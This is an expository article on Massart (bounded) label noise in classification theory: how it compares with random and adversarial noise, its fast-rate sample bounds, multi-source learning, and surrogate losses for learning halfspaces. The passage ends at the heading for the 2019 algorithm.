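# Massart (bounded) label noise: classification between random and adversarial label errors

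## What bounded label noise is, and the two extremes it lies between

Massart noise, also called bounded noise, is a model of wrong labels in a classifier's training data. Each input has its own probability of being mislabeled. The learner does not know these probabilities, only that none exceeds a bound below one half. The model lies between two older ones. In the milder one, every label is equally likely to be wrong, and efficient algorithms can still learn a linear classifier. In the harsher one, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, and learning a linear classifier becomes computationally intractable.

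### Labels, halfspaces and two kinds of error

In binary classification, a learner receives examples, each an input x with a label of +1 or −1, and must produce a rule that labels new inputs. For example, the input might be an email represented as a list of numbers, and the label might record whether it is spam. The inputs come independently from one distribution, which the learner usually does not know. A guarantee that holds for every distribution is called distribution-free. The correct label of x is f(x), where the target function f is an unknown rule from a known class. Without some such restriction on f, the learner could infer nothing about inputs it has not seen.

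Much of the theory concerns halfspaces, which are linear classifiers. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and answers +1 if the sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise, so the label depends on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, trace the problem of learning a halfspace back to Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958. When every label is correct, linear programming solves this problem efficiently for any distribution of inputs, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy.

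Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among the causes of wrong labels. When the observed label y can differ from the correct label f(x), there are two ways to score a classifier g. Its error is the probability that g(x) differs from y, and its clean error is the probability that g(x) differs from f(x). Clean error is usually what matters to the classifier's users, but the learner sees only y and can therefore estimate only the error. Diochnos defines successful learning by clean error, while Diakonikolas and colleagues state their guarantees for error on the noisy labels. OPT is the lowest error of any classifier in the class, and it is above zero under noise because even f disagrees with the wrong labels.

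### Three ways to produce a wrong label

The flip rate η(x) is the probability that the label observed for input x differs from f(x). Models of label noise differ in which functions η they allow.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced random classification noise (RCN), in which the learner receives the wrong label for each example independently with probability η. This probability is below one half and is the same for every input x.

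Massart noise differs from random classification noise only in that the probability η(x) of flipping a label may vary with the input x. It can vary in any way, as long as η(x) ≤ η < 1/2 everywhere. Such variation is plausible, as Diochnos points out, because human experts find some cases harder to label than others, especially those close to the boundary between the classes. The learner may know the noise bound η but not the function η(x). The gap h = 1 − 2η measures how far the bound is from pure chance. It is 1 when there are no label errors, and near 0 when some labels may be little better than coin tosses.

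Under adversarial label noise, also called agnostic noise, label flips need not be random. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) describes an adversary who may flip the labels on any η fraction of the examples but cannot change the inputs. If η is 0.1, for example, the adversary can set the flip rate η(x) to 1 on a chosen tenth of the inputs and to 0 on the rest.

RCN is the special case of Massart noise in which η(x) equals η everywhere, and Massart noise is in turn a special case of adversarial label noise. A guarantee proved for adversarial noise therefore holds for Massart noise too, and a proof that learning is hard under RCN would also apply to Massart noise. Halfspaces are much easier to learn under RCN than under adversarial noise. Under RCN, Blum and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm in the 1990s whose error comes arbitrarily close to η, the lowest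 error any classifier can achieve in that model. Under adversarial noise, Daniely proved in 2016, using an assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can reliably do even slightly better than guessing. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) adds that Daniely's result holds even when the best possible error shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, meaning that some halfspace fits nearly all the labels.

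### A random share of the labels in hostile hands

Massart noise has a second description that makes its place between the two extremes easier to see. Suppose an adversary gets control of each label with probability η, independently of the input, and may then keep or flip it. If the adversary flips a fraction q(x) of the labels it controls at input x, the flip rate at x is η · q(x), which lies between 0 and η. Conversely, any flip rates η(x) that respect the bound arise in this way, with q(x) = η(x)/η. The adversary is only a way to state the worst case, so a proof that holds against it also covers patterns of error that nobody intended.

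Label errors sometimes come from people who are actually hostile. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of crowdsourced labelling, in which an agency distributes the work at random and some of the workers are untrustworthy. If one worker in ten is hostile, each photograph has a 10% chance of reaching a hostile worker. These workers might mislabel every photograph of one kind and label all the others correctly, which gives a flip rate of 0.1 on that kind and 0 elsewhere. They cannot push any flip rate above 0.1, because they don't choose which photographs they receive.

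That calculation is correct only if the honest workers make no mistakes. If they mislabel a blurred photograph 45% of the time, the hostile tenth of workers can raise its flip rate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. This is above one half, so the noise is no longer Massart noise with any bound. Whether real flip rates stay below one half has to be measured.

Chen and colleagues note that the equivalence is literally true only for an oblivious adversary, one who fixes the choice for each input beforehand. An adaptive adversary could look at all the inputs, see which labels it controls, and coordinate the errors. The labels would then no longer be independent, so Diochnos treats the adaptive version as a separate model, malicious classification noise. In practice the difference has mattered little for algorithms. Chen and colleagues show that their own methods still work against the adaptive adversary,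 essentially because it can corrupt only the labels in its random share.

An attacker who picks which examples to corrupt is much more dangerous. Diochnos uses this to distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker chooses where to make a limited number of changes, from noise, where a random process decides where corruption can occur. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz studied an extreme version in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (2002), where the adversary sees the examples drawn before choosing which ones to replace.

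An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage than one who controls a random set of the same size. Suppose a region holds 10% of the inputs and a poisoner flips 51% of the labels there, which is 5.1% of all labels. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes, from a class flexible enough to treat the region separately, will get the entire region wrong. Diochnos works out an attack of this kind on rules for strings of bits, in which a budget only slightly larger than ε/2 forces a clean error of at least ε. If the attacker instead controls a random 5.1% of the labels, the attack fails, because about 95% of the labels in every region are out of its reach. Judged by whether the attacker chooses the examples, adversarial label noise belongs with poisoning despite its name.

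The Massart adversary also cannot change the inputs. Under malicious noise, an older model due to Valiant, a random share of the examples goes to an adversary who may replace both input and label. Diochnos reproduces the classic proof limiting how much of this noise a learner can tolerate. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on a single input v, which has probability ε. If the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, it can present v with the wrong label exactly as often as v appears with the right one, and the data then look the same whichever rule is true. To guarantee a clean error below 10%, such corruption must therefore stay below about 9%. Under Massart noise, v appears only at its natural rate, and most of its labels are correct.

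### Two neighbouring models

Under Tsybakov noise, the flip rate may come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but the condition limits the share of inputs where it is close to 1/2. In a common form of the condition, the share of inputs with a flip rate of at least 1/2 − t is at most A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2, where A > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are constants.

In class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the correct class. For example, annotators might miss 30% of spam but wrongly flag only 2% of genuine mail. The two rates are usually required to sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed 1/2.

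| Model | What the flip rate may depend on | Limit | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing | One rate for all inputs, below 1/2 | Nobody; the same coin decides every label |
| Class-conditional noise | The correct class | Two rates with a sum below 1 | Nobody; one coin for each class |
| Massart noise | The input, in any way | At most η < 1/2 at every input | An adversary may set the rates; coins decide the labels |
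| Tsybakov noise | The input, in any way | May approach 1/2, on a controlled share of inputs | An adversary may set the rates; coins decide the labels |
| Adversarial label noise | Anything | None at a single input, only on the total share of wrong labels | An adversary picks the labels to corrupt |

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) classifies RCN as a special case of Massart noise, and Massart noise as a special case of Tsybakov noise. Class-conditional noise with both rates below 1/2 is also Massart noise, because the input determines the correct class. The noise bound is the larger of the two rates. Instance-dependent noise is a broader term for any label noise whose flip rate depends on the input, with or without a bound.

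### What the noisy labels reveal about a classifier

One identity links the error of a classifier, which the learner can estimate, to its disagreements with the target function. Fix an input x. If g(x) equals f(x), then g disagrees with the observed label exactly when the label has flipped, which happens with probability η(x). If g(x) differs from f(x), then g disagrees with the observed label exactly when the label has not flipped, with probability 1 − η(x). A mistake at x therefore raises the chance of disagreement by 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over the inputs, and writing 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, gives

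error(g) = OPT + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{g(x) differs from f(x)}].

The first term is the error of f, which is the average flip rate E[η(x)]. It equals OPT because the factor 1 − 2η(x) is at least h > 0 under Massart noise, so any classifier that differs from f on a set of inputs with positive probability has a higher error. f is therefore the best of all classifiers on the noisy labels, not just the best in the class. The same lower bound implies that the clean error of g is at most (error(g) − OPT)/h.

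All this fails when a flip rate exceeds one half. Suppose that half of the inputs are positive, and that the flip rate is 0.6 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones. The target function then has error 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, while a classifier that always answers −1 has error 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. More data would only give the learner stronger evidence for the wrong answer. Diochnos mentions pseudo-labels as a realistic source of such errors. An earlier model produces these labels, and they can be wrong more than half the time on the parts of the domain where that model is biased.

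Under RCN the identity reduces to error(g) = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error(g), a formula that goes back to Angluin and Laird. Ranking classifiers by error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by clean error. Under Massart noise, f still has the lowest error, but the order of the other classifiers can change.

Suppose 90% of the inputs have flip rate 0.02 and the other 10% have flip rate 0.2. The noise bound is 0.2, and OPT is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038. Classifier A is wrong about the true labels of 5% of all inputs, all with flip rate 0.02. Classifier B is wrong about the true labels of 7% of all inputs, all with flip rate 0.2. On the observed labels, A has error 0.038 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.086 and B has error 0.038 + 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.080, so B looks better even though it gets more true labels wrong.

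If every input had flip rate 0.2, A would have error 0.230 and B 0.242, which ranks them correctly. Cutting the noise on nine tenths of the inputs reversed the ranking. Chen and colleagues note that a Massart adversary can only remove noise compared with RCN at rate η, yet this seemingly helpful change breaks algorithms that work under RCN, because those algorithms rely on one fixed rate. They also explain that the factor 1 − 2η(x) acts as a weight on the inputs, so learning from the noisy labels resembles learning from correct labels under a distribution that gives noisy inputs less weight. In the example, a quiet input counts 1.6 times as much as a noisy one. The learner knows neither the weights nor which inputs are noisy.

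Much of the theory also concerns the gap between the noise bound, 0.2, and OPT, 0.038, because the efficient distribution-free algorithms for halfspaces guarantee an error near the noise bound, not near OPT. That guarantee is weak in the example. By the identity, a classifier with error 0.2 can disagree with the correct label on as many as 21% of the inputs (all of the noisy tenth, plus another 10.6% from the quiet part), although only 3.8% of the training labels are wrong.

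### Origins of the model, and a trap in the notation

According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, a very similar model of asymmetric random noise goes back to Vapnik in 1982. Learning theorists arrived at the idea separately, by asking how much corruption a learner can tolerate. In 1988 Robert Sloan, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a version in which an adversary controls a random share of the labels, and asked whether an efficient learner for it exists. Sloan's 1989 thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*, explains the motive: earlier work had treated one very benign type of noise and one very malicious type, and Sloan wanted to find where the dividing line falls between them. Learners can tolerate a large amount of malicious classification noise if computing time is unlimited. Sloan's *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (1992) withdrew one algorithm from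 the 1988 paper, but that algorithm dealt with corrupted inputs, so the label model was unaffected. Rivest and Sloan returned to the model in 1994.

The present name, "Massart noise", comes from statistics. It caught on after Massart and Nédélec's *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (2006), which assumed a positive gap and proved that learning can then proceed at a faster rate. Statisticians usually call the assumption a margin condition, although it doesn't involve the distance between inputs and a hyperplane.

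The symbol η(x) has different meanings in statistics and learning theory. Massart and Nédélec, like most statisticians, use it for the probability that the label is 1, with labels 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. In learning theory, it is the flip rate. An input whose label is 1 with probability 0.98 therefore has η(x) = 0.98 in statistics and η(x) = 0.02 in learning theory. Massart and Nédélec's condition |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h is equivalent to a flip rate of at most (1 − h)/2.

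The two conventions also define the correct label differently. The statisticians' target is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label, so by definition the flip rate cannot exceed one half. If most annotators mislabel an input, their wrong label becomes the target for that input. In learning theory, f is the true rule, and the bound is a claim, which could be false, about how often people or instruments mislabel an input.

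## Proofs about sample size: how many noisy examples are enough

If every flip rate is below one half, the true label is also the more probable one, so the two conventions agree on the target. The proofs below bound the number of examples a learner needs to find that target, with no limit on computing time. The natural method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks, from all the classifiers in the class, one that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy sample. ERM uses neither the noise bound nor the flip rates. In practice, it is usually far too slow to run on noisy data for halfspaces in many dimensions.

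Richer classes need more data, since a class that can fit any pattern of labels can also fit the wrong ones. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1.

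### Slow and fast rates

The excess error of a classifier is its error minus OPT. Suppose f belongs to the class and nothing more is known about the flip rates. After n examples, the expected excess error of ERM is then at most of order sqrt(V/n), and no learner can improve on that order for every distribution. When all labels are correct the excess error is much smaller, of order V/n up to a logarithm. Massart and Nédélec filled in the range between these two cases. Once the gap h exceeds sqrt(V/n), they proved, the expected excess error of ERM is at most a constant times

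V/(nh) · (1 + log(nh²/V)).

With V = 10, n = 10,000 and a noise bound of 0.2, h is 0.6. Ignoring constants, the excess error without the bound is about sqrt(0.001) = 0.032. With the bound, V/(nh) is 0.0017 and the factor in brackets is 6.9, so the excess error is about 0.011. By the inequality in the previous section, the clean error is then at most 0.011/0.6, or about 2%. The advantage grows with the sample size. At n = 100,000, the excess error is about 0.010 without the bound and 0.0015 with it.

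If the gap h is below sqrt(V/n), which in the example means a noise bound above 0.484, the guarantee falls back to sqrt(V/n). Massart and Nédélec also proved that for every learner and every class with V between 2 and n, there is a distribution respecting the gap on which the expected excess error is at least a constant times the smaller of sqrt(V/n) and V/(nh). ERM is therefore as good as any method, up to the logarithm.

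These guarantees depend on the largest flip rate and don't require OPT to be small. An earlier refinement by Devroye and Lugosi instead bounded the excess error in terms of OPT, at order sqrt(OPT · V/n), again up to a logarithm. That matches the noise-free rate only if OPT shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If every input has flip rate 1/4, OPT stays at 1/4 however large the sample is, but Massart and Nédélec's bound is still of order V/n times a logarithm.

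### Why the noise bound speeds up learning

The proof is short when the class contains a finite number M of classifiers, including f. Yan's *Fast rate under margin condition* gives a version with explicit constants. On each example, a classifier g scores +1 if it gets the observed label wrong and f gets it right, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The mean of this score over the distribution is the excess error of g, written Δ below.

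The score can differ from 0 only where g(x) differs from f(x), because g and f are evaluated on the same noisy labels, and a flipped label on an input where they agree counts equally against both. The score's variance is therefore at most the probability that g and f disagree, which under Massart noise is at most Δ/h. So a classifier that is nearly as good as f has a score that hardly varies.

Bernstein's inequality turns a small variance into a small sampling error. It limits the chance that the average of n independent, bounded scores strays far from its mean, and the limit is tighter when the variance is lower. Let δ be the probability of failure that the learner will accept, and let L = ln(M/δ). Applying the inequality to each of the M classifiers with failure probability δ/M shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of every classifier on the sample falls short of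 its mean by at most

the larger of sqrt(4 · variance · L/n) and 8L/(3n).

ERM chose its classifier because no other makes fewer mistakes on the sample. In particular f does not, so the average score of the chosen classifier is at most 0. Its mean Δ is then at most the quantity just given. Suppose the square root is the larger of the two. Substituting Δ/h for the variance gives Δ ≤ sqrt(4ΔL/(nh)), with Δ on both sides. Squaring and dividing by Δ leaves

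Δ ≤ 4 ln(M/δ)/(nh).

If 8L/(3n) is the larger term, Δ is even smaller. Without a noise bound, the variance could be as large as 1, and the same steps would give only Δ ≤ 2 sqrt(L/n). For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples, a noise bound of 0.2 and a 5% chance of failure, the excess error is guaranteed to be at most 0.0066 with the noise bound and 0.063 without it, constants included.

Most interesting classes are infinite, so adding up M small failure probabilities no longer works. Massart and Nédélec instead used an inequality of Talagrand's that controls the whole class at once, and weighted each classifier by its excess error to get tighter bounds for those close to f. Their proof uses the link between variance and excess error in the same way.

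The argument concerns differences in error between classifiers. The learner finds a good classifier quickly but takes longer to estimate its error rate, because the fraction of the sample that any single classifier gets wrong still fluctuates by an amount of order 1/sqrt(n).

### Where the hard cases are

Massart and Nédélec observed that the worst distributions in the earlier lower bounds have flip rates arbitrarily close to 1/2. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the class can label V equally common inputs in any way, and each has flip rate (1 − r)/2. Each input appears about n/V times in the sample, and mislabeling it adds r to the error rate on that input. If r is much larger than sqrt(V/n), the majority label at each input is usually correct. If r is much smaller, the learner mislabels many inputs, but this adds very little error. The excess error is largest when r is about sqrt(V/n),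 and it is then of that order too.

With V = 10 and n = 10,000, the most damaging flip rate is about 0.484. Each of the ten inputs appears about 1,000 times, but the majority label is still wrong about one time in six.

A noise bound of 0.2 rules out such flip rates. To keep the learner uncertain, an adversary must make the V inputs rare, so that each appears only about 1/h² times, and put the remaining probability on an input whose label is certain. The rare inputs have a total probability of about V/(nh²), and a wrong prediction on one of them raises the error rate on that input by h, so the excess error is of order V/(nh), as in the lower bound. In the example, the ten inputs together have a probability of 0.28%, and each appears about three times among the 10,000 examples.

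### The logarithm, and why halfspaces need it

For some classes the logarithm in the upper bound is unnecessary. If the class consists of every possible labelling of V inputs, Massart and Nédélec showed that the best achievable excess error is of order V/(nh) exactly. Halfspaces are different. In d ≥ 2 dimensions one can place any number of points so that halfspaces can cut off every group of up to d/2 of them. The positive inputs may then be any small group hidden among a great many candidates, and the logarithm is the price of locating them. Their lower bound for halfspaces is a constant times

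(1 − h) · d/(nh) · (1 + log(nh²/d)).

Massart and Nédélec did not know whether the factor 1 − h could be removed. It is still 0.4 at a noise bound of 0.2, so it matters only when labels are almost clean. When labels are entirely clean, a learner that may output something other than a halfspace can avoid the logarithm. Hanneke proved in 2016 that a majority vote over many ERM classifiers, each trained on a different part of the sample, achieves order V/n, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) recount in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*.

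VC dimension alone therefore can't predict whether ERM incurs the logarithmic factor. The star number explains part of the difference. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one central classifier and, for each input, another classifier that differs from the central one on that input and none of the others. The star number is infinite for halfspaces in the plane because, given any number of points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, report a bound for ERM under Massart noise in which the logarithmic factor is at most the logarithm of the star number, so it stops growing with n when the star number is finite.

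*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) notes that, for noise-free labels, every version of ERM has an error of order 1/n on every distribution if and only if the star number is finite. Halfspaces in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke showed that under noise, even the star number and the VC dimension together do not determine the error rate. They instead use a measure of how many distinguishable classifiers lie close to f, which gives matching upper and lower bounds under mild conditions.

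### When some flip rates approach one half

Hanneke and colleagues use logistic regression to show how restrictive Massart noise can be. In that model, the probability of a positive label rises smoothly from one side of a hyperplane to the other and equals 1/2 on the hyperplane. Massart noise therefore requires that no inputs lie near the hyperplane, while Tsybakov noise requires only that few do.

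The proof for Massart noise extends to Tsybakov noise with one change. Under Tsybakov noise with parameter α, the probability that g and f disagree is at most a constant times Δ^α, rather than at most Δ/h. The same bound holds for the variance, so the final step becomes Δ ≤ sqrt(C · Δ^α · L/n) for some constant C. Solving for Δ gives an excess error of order (L/n)^(1/(2−α)). This approaches the slow rate 1/sqrt(n) as α falls to 0 and the fast rate 1/n as α rises to 1. Yan points out that ERM does not need to know α, because it picks the same classifier whatever α is.

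For example, if flip rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, no bound below 1/2 holds for all of them. But the share of inputs with flip rates within t of 1/2 is only 2t, which corresponds to α = 1/2. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error is about 0.001^(2/3) = 0.010. The slow rate gives 0.032 and the noise-free rate gives 0.001.

For general VC classes, Massart and Nédélec's version of this rate had a logarithmic factor missing from their lower bound, and this gap remained for twenty years. Hanneke and colleagues removed the extra factor in August 2026. For sufficiently large samples, their learner has an excess error of order ((V + log(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the best possible. It divides the inputs into regions within which the noise level is similar, so each region nearly satisfies Massart's condition,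 and returns a classifier from the class that meets a separate error limit in each region.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for halfspaces. The theorem covers only α below 1, with a constant that depends on α, and for any such α the rate is slower than V/n by more than a logarithmic factor. Under Massart noise, the lower bound for halfspaces still includes the logarithmic factor.

### A weaker condition, and what it costs

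Under both Massart and Tsybakov noise, the correct label is the one that annotators give most often. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) drop that requirement in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, which considers chest X-rays with automatically extracted labels, a small subset of which experts have checked. In their setting, two patients with identical images can have different correct labels, because one may have pneumonia and the other not. Positive and negative cases have separate flip rates, as in class-conditional noise, but both rates may vary with the input, and they must sum to less than 1 at every input.

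In the earlier example, the error rates are 0.6 for missed positives and 0.1 for false alarms. If a share p of the cases at an input are truly positive, the share of positive observed labels is 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.3p. Even if every case is positive, only 40% of the labels are, so the most frequent label is wrong. The labels are still informative because the observed share rises with p, as it does whenever the two error rates sum to less than 1. Cases are mostly positive exactly when the observed share exceeds 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a learner that uses a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5 recovers the best classifier.

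To find that threshold, the learner must know the two rates, or at least their difference, and can't always estimate these from noisy labels alone. If 40% of the labels at an input are positive, every true label there may be positive, with a missed-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Or every true label may be negative, with a missed-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. Both pairs of rates sum to less than 1, and the observed labels look the same however many the learner collects. Requiring the rates to sum to less than 1 is therefore a weaker condition than a Massart noise bound, which keeps each rate below 1/2 and would rule out the first case.

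This is why Zhu and colleagues need expert-checked labels. If the rates are the same for all inputs, a small audit is enough. With 100 checked positives and 100 checked negatives, the estimated threshold in the example would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.25, far from the values of 0.10 for purely negative inputs and 0.40 for purely positive ones. If the rates vary with the input, two unknown functions must be estimated from the audit, and the sample size needed depends on how hard they are to learn.

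### Several sources of data at once

Often the examples come from several places, such as k hospitals with different patients but the same correct rule f. The learner must find a classifier for each hospital with an excess error of at most ε, ideally by sharing data between them. Without noise, this takes a total of order (V + k)/ε examples, up to logarithms. If the labels may be wrong in any way, it takes (V + k)/ε². For a single source, Massart noise with a fixed gap brings the rate back to V/ε, so one might expect (V + k)/ε here too.

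*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, February 2026) proved that this is false. Its algorithm shows where the extra examples are needed. It pools examples from all k hospitals and runs ERM on the mixture, which takes about V/ε examples. If the excess error is small on average over the hospitals, it must be fairly small at no fewer than half of them. The algorithm keeps the classifier for those hospitals and repeats with the rest, so about log k rounds are enough. Learning keeps its fast rate, and the hospitals share the examples it uses.

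But the algorithm also has to find out which hospitals the classifier suits, and this testing is slow. Suppose the flip rate is 1/4 everywhere and known. To tell an error of 0.25 from an error of 0.25 + ε by counting mistakes takes about 1/ε² examples from each hospital. Comparing the classifier with f would take only about 1/ε, by the variance argument above, but nobody has f. A learner could train a good substitute for f at each hospital separately, at a cost of V/ε each. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that no method avoids this choice. The total is at least of order

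V/ε + k · min(1/ε², V/ε).

The proof places a difficult case at one unknown hospital. The correct rule there is either negative everywhere or positive on V rare inputs scattered among V² candidates. An always-negative classifier has error 1/4 in the first case and 1/4 + ε in the second. The learner can detect the difference through a slightly higher overall share of positive labels, which takes 1/ε² examples, or by seeing the same rare inputs repeatedly, which takes V/ε. The learner doesn't know which hospital has the difficult case, so it has to examine them all.

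For V = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the hoped-for total was 105,000 examples. The actual requirement is on the order of 100,000 for learning plus 500,000 for testing. Sharing is still worthwhile, because learning each hospital's classifier separately would take 5 million. The formal lower bound assumes that V and 1/ε are both at least 40 million, so it describes how the required number of examples grows but does not predict that number for a study this size.

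The same work found a difference between Massart noise and RCN that appears only with several sources. Diochnos shows that, with one source, ERM needs no more examples when an adversary chooses which labels to flip from a random subset than when the whole subset flips. With several sources, the number of examples needed depends on the error the learner must match. If the target at each hospital is the known noise bound, as it would be under RCN, a sample size of the order above is enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the target is each hospital's own OPT, which is unknown and may be lower under Massart noise, the learner needs at least a further k · sqrt(V)/ε examples. This term exceeds the number of examples needed for testing only when V exceeds 1/ε², or 10,000 in the example. It is still open whether matching OPT takes as many as kV/ε examples, which would make sharing data between hospitals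 useless.

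## Proofs by algorithm: learning a halfspace efficiently from any input distribution

ERM needs few examples to find a good halfspace, but it has to search for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Hyperplanes can split 10,000 points with 100 coordinates each in more than 10^240 ways. When every label is correct, linear programming finds the best split without trying them all. For 31 years, no one knew whether anything similar was possible under Massart noise.

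### The question from 1988 to 2019

In 1988 Sloan asked his question about disjunctions, rules that output +1 when an input has at least one feature from an unknown list. For example, a filter that flags an email if it contains any of a dozen particular words is a disjunction. It is also a halfspace, because it is equivalent to counting the listed words and outputting +1 if the count is at least one. In 1997 Cohen asked the same question about halfspaces in general.

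In *Machine Learning*, a tutorial for theoretical computer scientists, Blum (2003) asked whether a polynomial-time learner can get its error below 49% when each example gets its label from a disjunction f with probability 99% and from an arbitrary function g with probability 1%. Blum thought this might be easier than the same problem with adversarial noise, since the adversary has less control, but said it was still open. If g is always the opposite of f, the noise is RCN, and the problem is easy even at a noise rate of 49%.

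Blum's target of 49% error is very modest, since the disjunction f has an error of at most 1% and a coin toss has 50%. Before 2019, researchers had made progress only under assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues then gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every distribution, every halfspace and every noise bound η below one half. Its error is at most η + ε, for any ε > 0 the user chooses. In Blum's problem, where no known efficient algorithm had achieved even 49%, this means an error of at most slightly more than 1%. A classifier with error η + ε disagrees with the target function on at most 2η + ε of the inputs, here about 2%.

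### Why a fixed noise rate is easier

Under RCN, flipping labels at rate η multiplies the average of y · g(x) by exactly 1 − 2η for any function g with values +1 and −1. A learner that knows η can therefore divide by that factor to recover the average that correct labels would have given. Many learning methods need only approximate averages from the data. In 1993 Kearns showed that every such method, now known as a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, can tolerate RCN. Under Massart noise the factor varies with the input and is unknown, so this general approach fails.

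For halfspaces, the same idea leads to a surrogate loss, a convex function that the learner minimizes in place of the number of mistakes. The number of mistakes is hard to minimize because it jumps as the hyperplane moves past an input. A convex function has no misleading local minima, so the learner can minimize it by moving downhill. *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (Bylander, 1994) did this for RCN with a modified Perceptron. Each update adds an average of misclassified examples to the weights, plus a correction vector that compensates for the noise. The method needs every input to lie at least a margin γ from the target hyperplane, after the inputs are scaled to length at most 1. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions* (Blum, Frieze and colleagues, 1996) removed the need for a margin.

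### The LeakyReLU loss

A halfspace with weights w computes the weighted sum w·x. Adding a constant coordinate to every input lets the threshold be 0. If w has length 1, |w·x| is the distance from x to the hyperplane.

The LeakyReLU loss has one parameter λ, between 0 and 1/2. The loss on an example x is (1 − λ)·|w·x| if w's prediction differs from the observed label, and −λ·|w·x| if they match. With λ = 0, correctly predicted examples have zero loss, and this is the loss used by the original Perceptron.

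Let err(w, x) be the probability that w gets the observed label of x wrong: η(x) where w agrees with the target function, 1 − η(x) elsewhere. The average loss at x is then

err(w, x)·(1 − λ)·|w·x| − (1 − err(w, x))·λ·|w·x| = (err(w, x) − λ)·|w·x|.

So the loss at each input is the error there minus λ, multiplied by the distance |w·x|. Averaging over all inputs gives the total loss L(w). Without the weight |w·x|, L(w) would be the error minus a constant, and minimizing it would solve the problem, but L(w) would no longer be convex.

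Under RCN with λ = η, the loss is 0 wherever w agrees with the target function, because err(w, x) = η there. Where w disagrees, the loss is (1 − 2η)·|w·x|, which is positive unless x lies on the hyperplane. Moitra explains in *Supervised Learning with Massart Noise* that the loss is 0 in the first case because the negative loss on correct labels offsets, on average, the positive loss on flipped ones. The target function therefore has loss 0, and no vector has a lower loss.

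Two problems remain. The zero vector also has loss 0, and a hyperplane can pass so close to inputs it misclassifies that they add almost nothing to the loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues solve the first by setting λ slightly above η, which makes the target's loss slightly negative. They solve the second by adding a little Gaussian noise to each input, so that a misclassified input adds to the loss even if it lies on the hyperplane. Minimizing this single convex function on roughly 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, then yields a halfspace with error at most η + ε, which is essentially OPT under RCN.

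### Cleaner labels can make the answer worse

Suppose there are only two inputs, and the target is w = (1, 0), which labels both of them +1. Input A = (0.1, 1) has clean labels. Input B = (0.1, −0.5) is three times as common and has a flip rate of 0.4. Both lie at distance 0.1 from the target hyperplane. (A is half a percent longer than 1, which makes no difference below.) With λ = 0.4, the loss formula gives these contributions:

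| Input | Probability | Flip rate | Contribution per unit of distance if w is right | Contribution per unit of distance if w is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| B = (0.1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.15 |

The target's loss is −0.10 × 0.1 = −0.010 at A and 0 at B. Turning w towards (0, 1) moves A farther from the boundary, which lowers the loss there. It also pushes B onto the wrong side, but B moves only half as fast as A. Among vectors of length at most 1, the minimizer is about (0.71, 0.71). It puts A at distance 0.78 on the correct side and B at distance 0.28 on the wrong side, for a loss of −0.078 + 0.042 = −0.035 (rounded). It mislabels B, so its error is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, while OPT is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

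If A also has a flip rate of 0.4, the noise is RCN and the credit at A disappears. Every vector that classifies both inputs correctly then has loss 0, and every other vector has a positive loss, so (0.71, 0.71) is no longer the minimizer. The method fails in the original example because A has no flipped labels to cancel the credit. Moving the boundary farther from A therefore lowers the loss, even though it misclassifies B.

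### The 2019 algorithm

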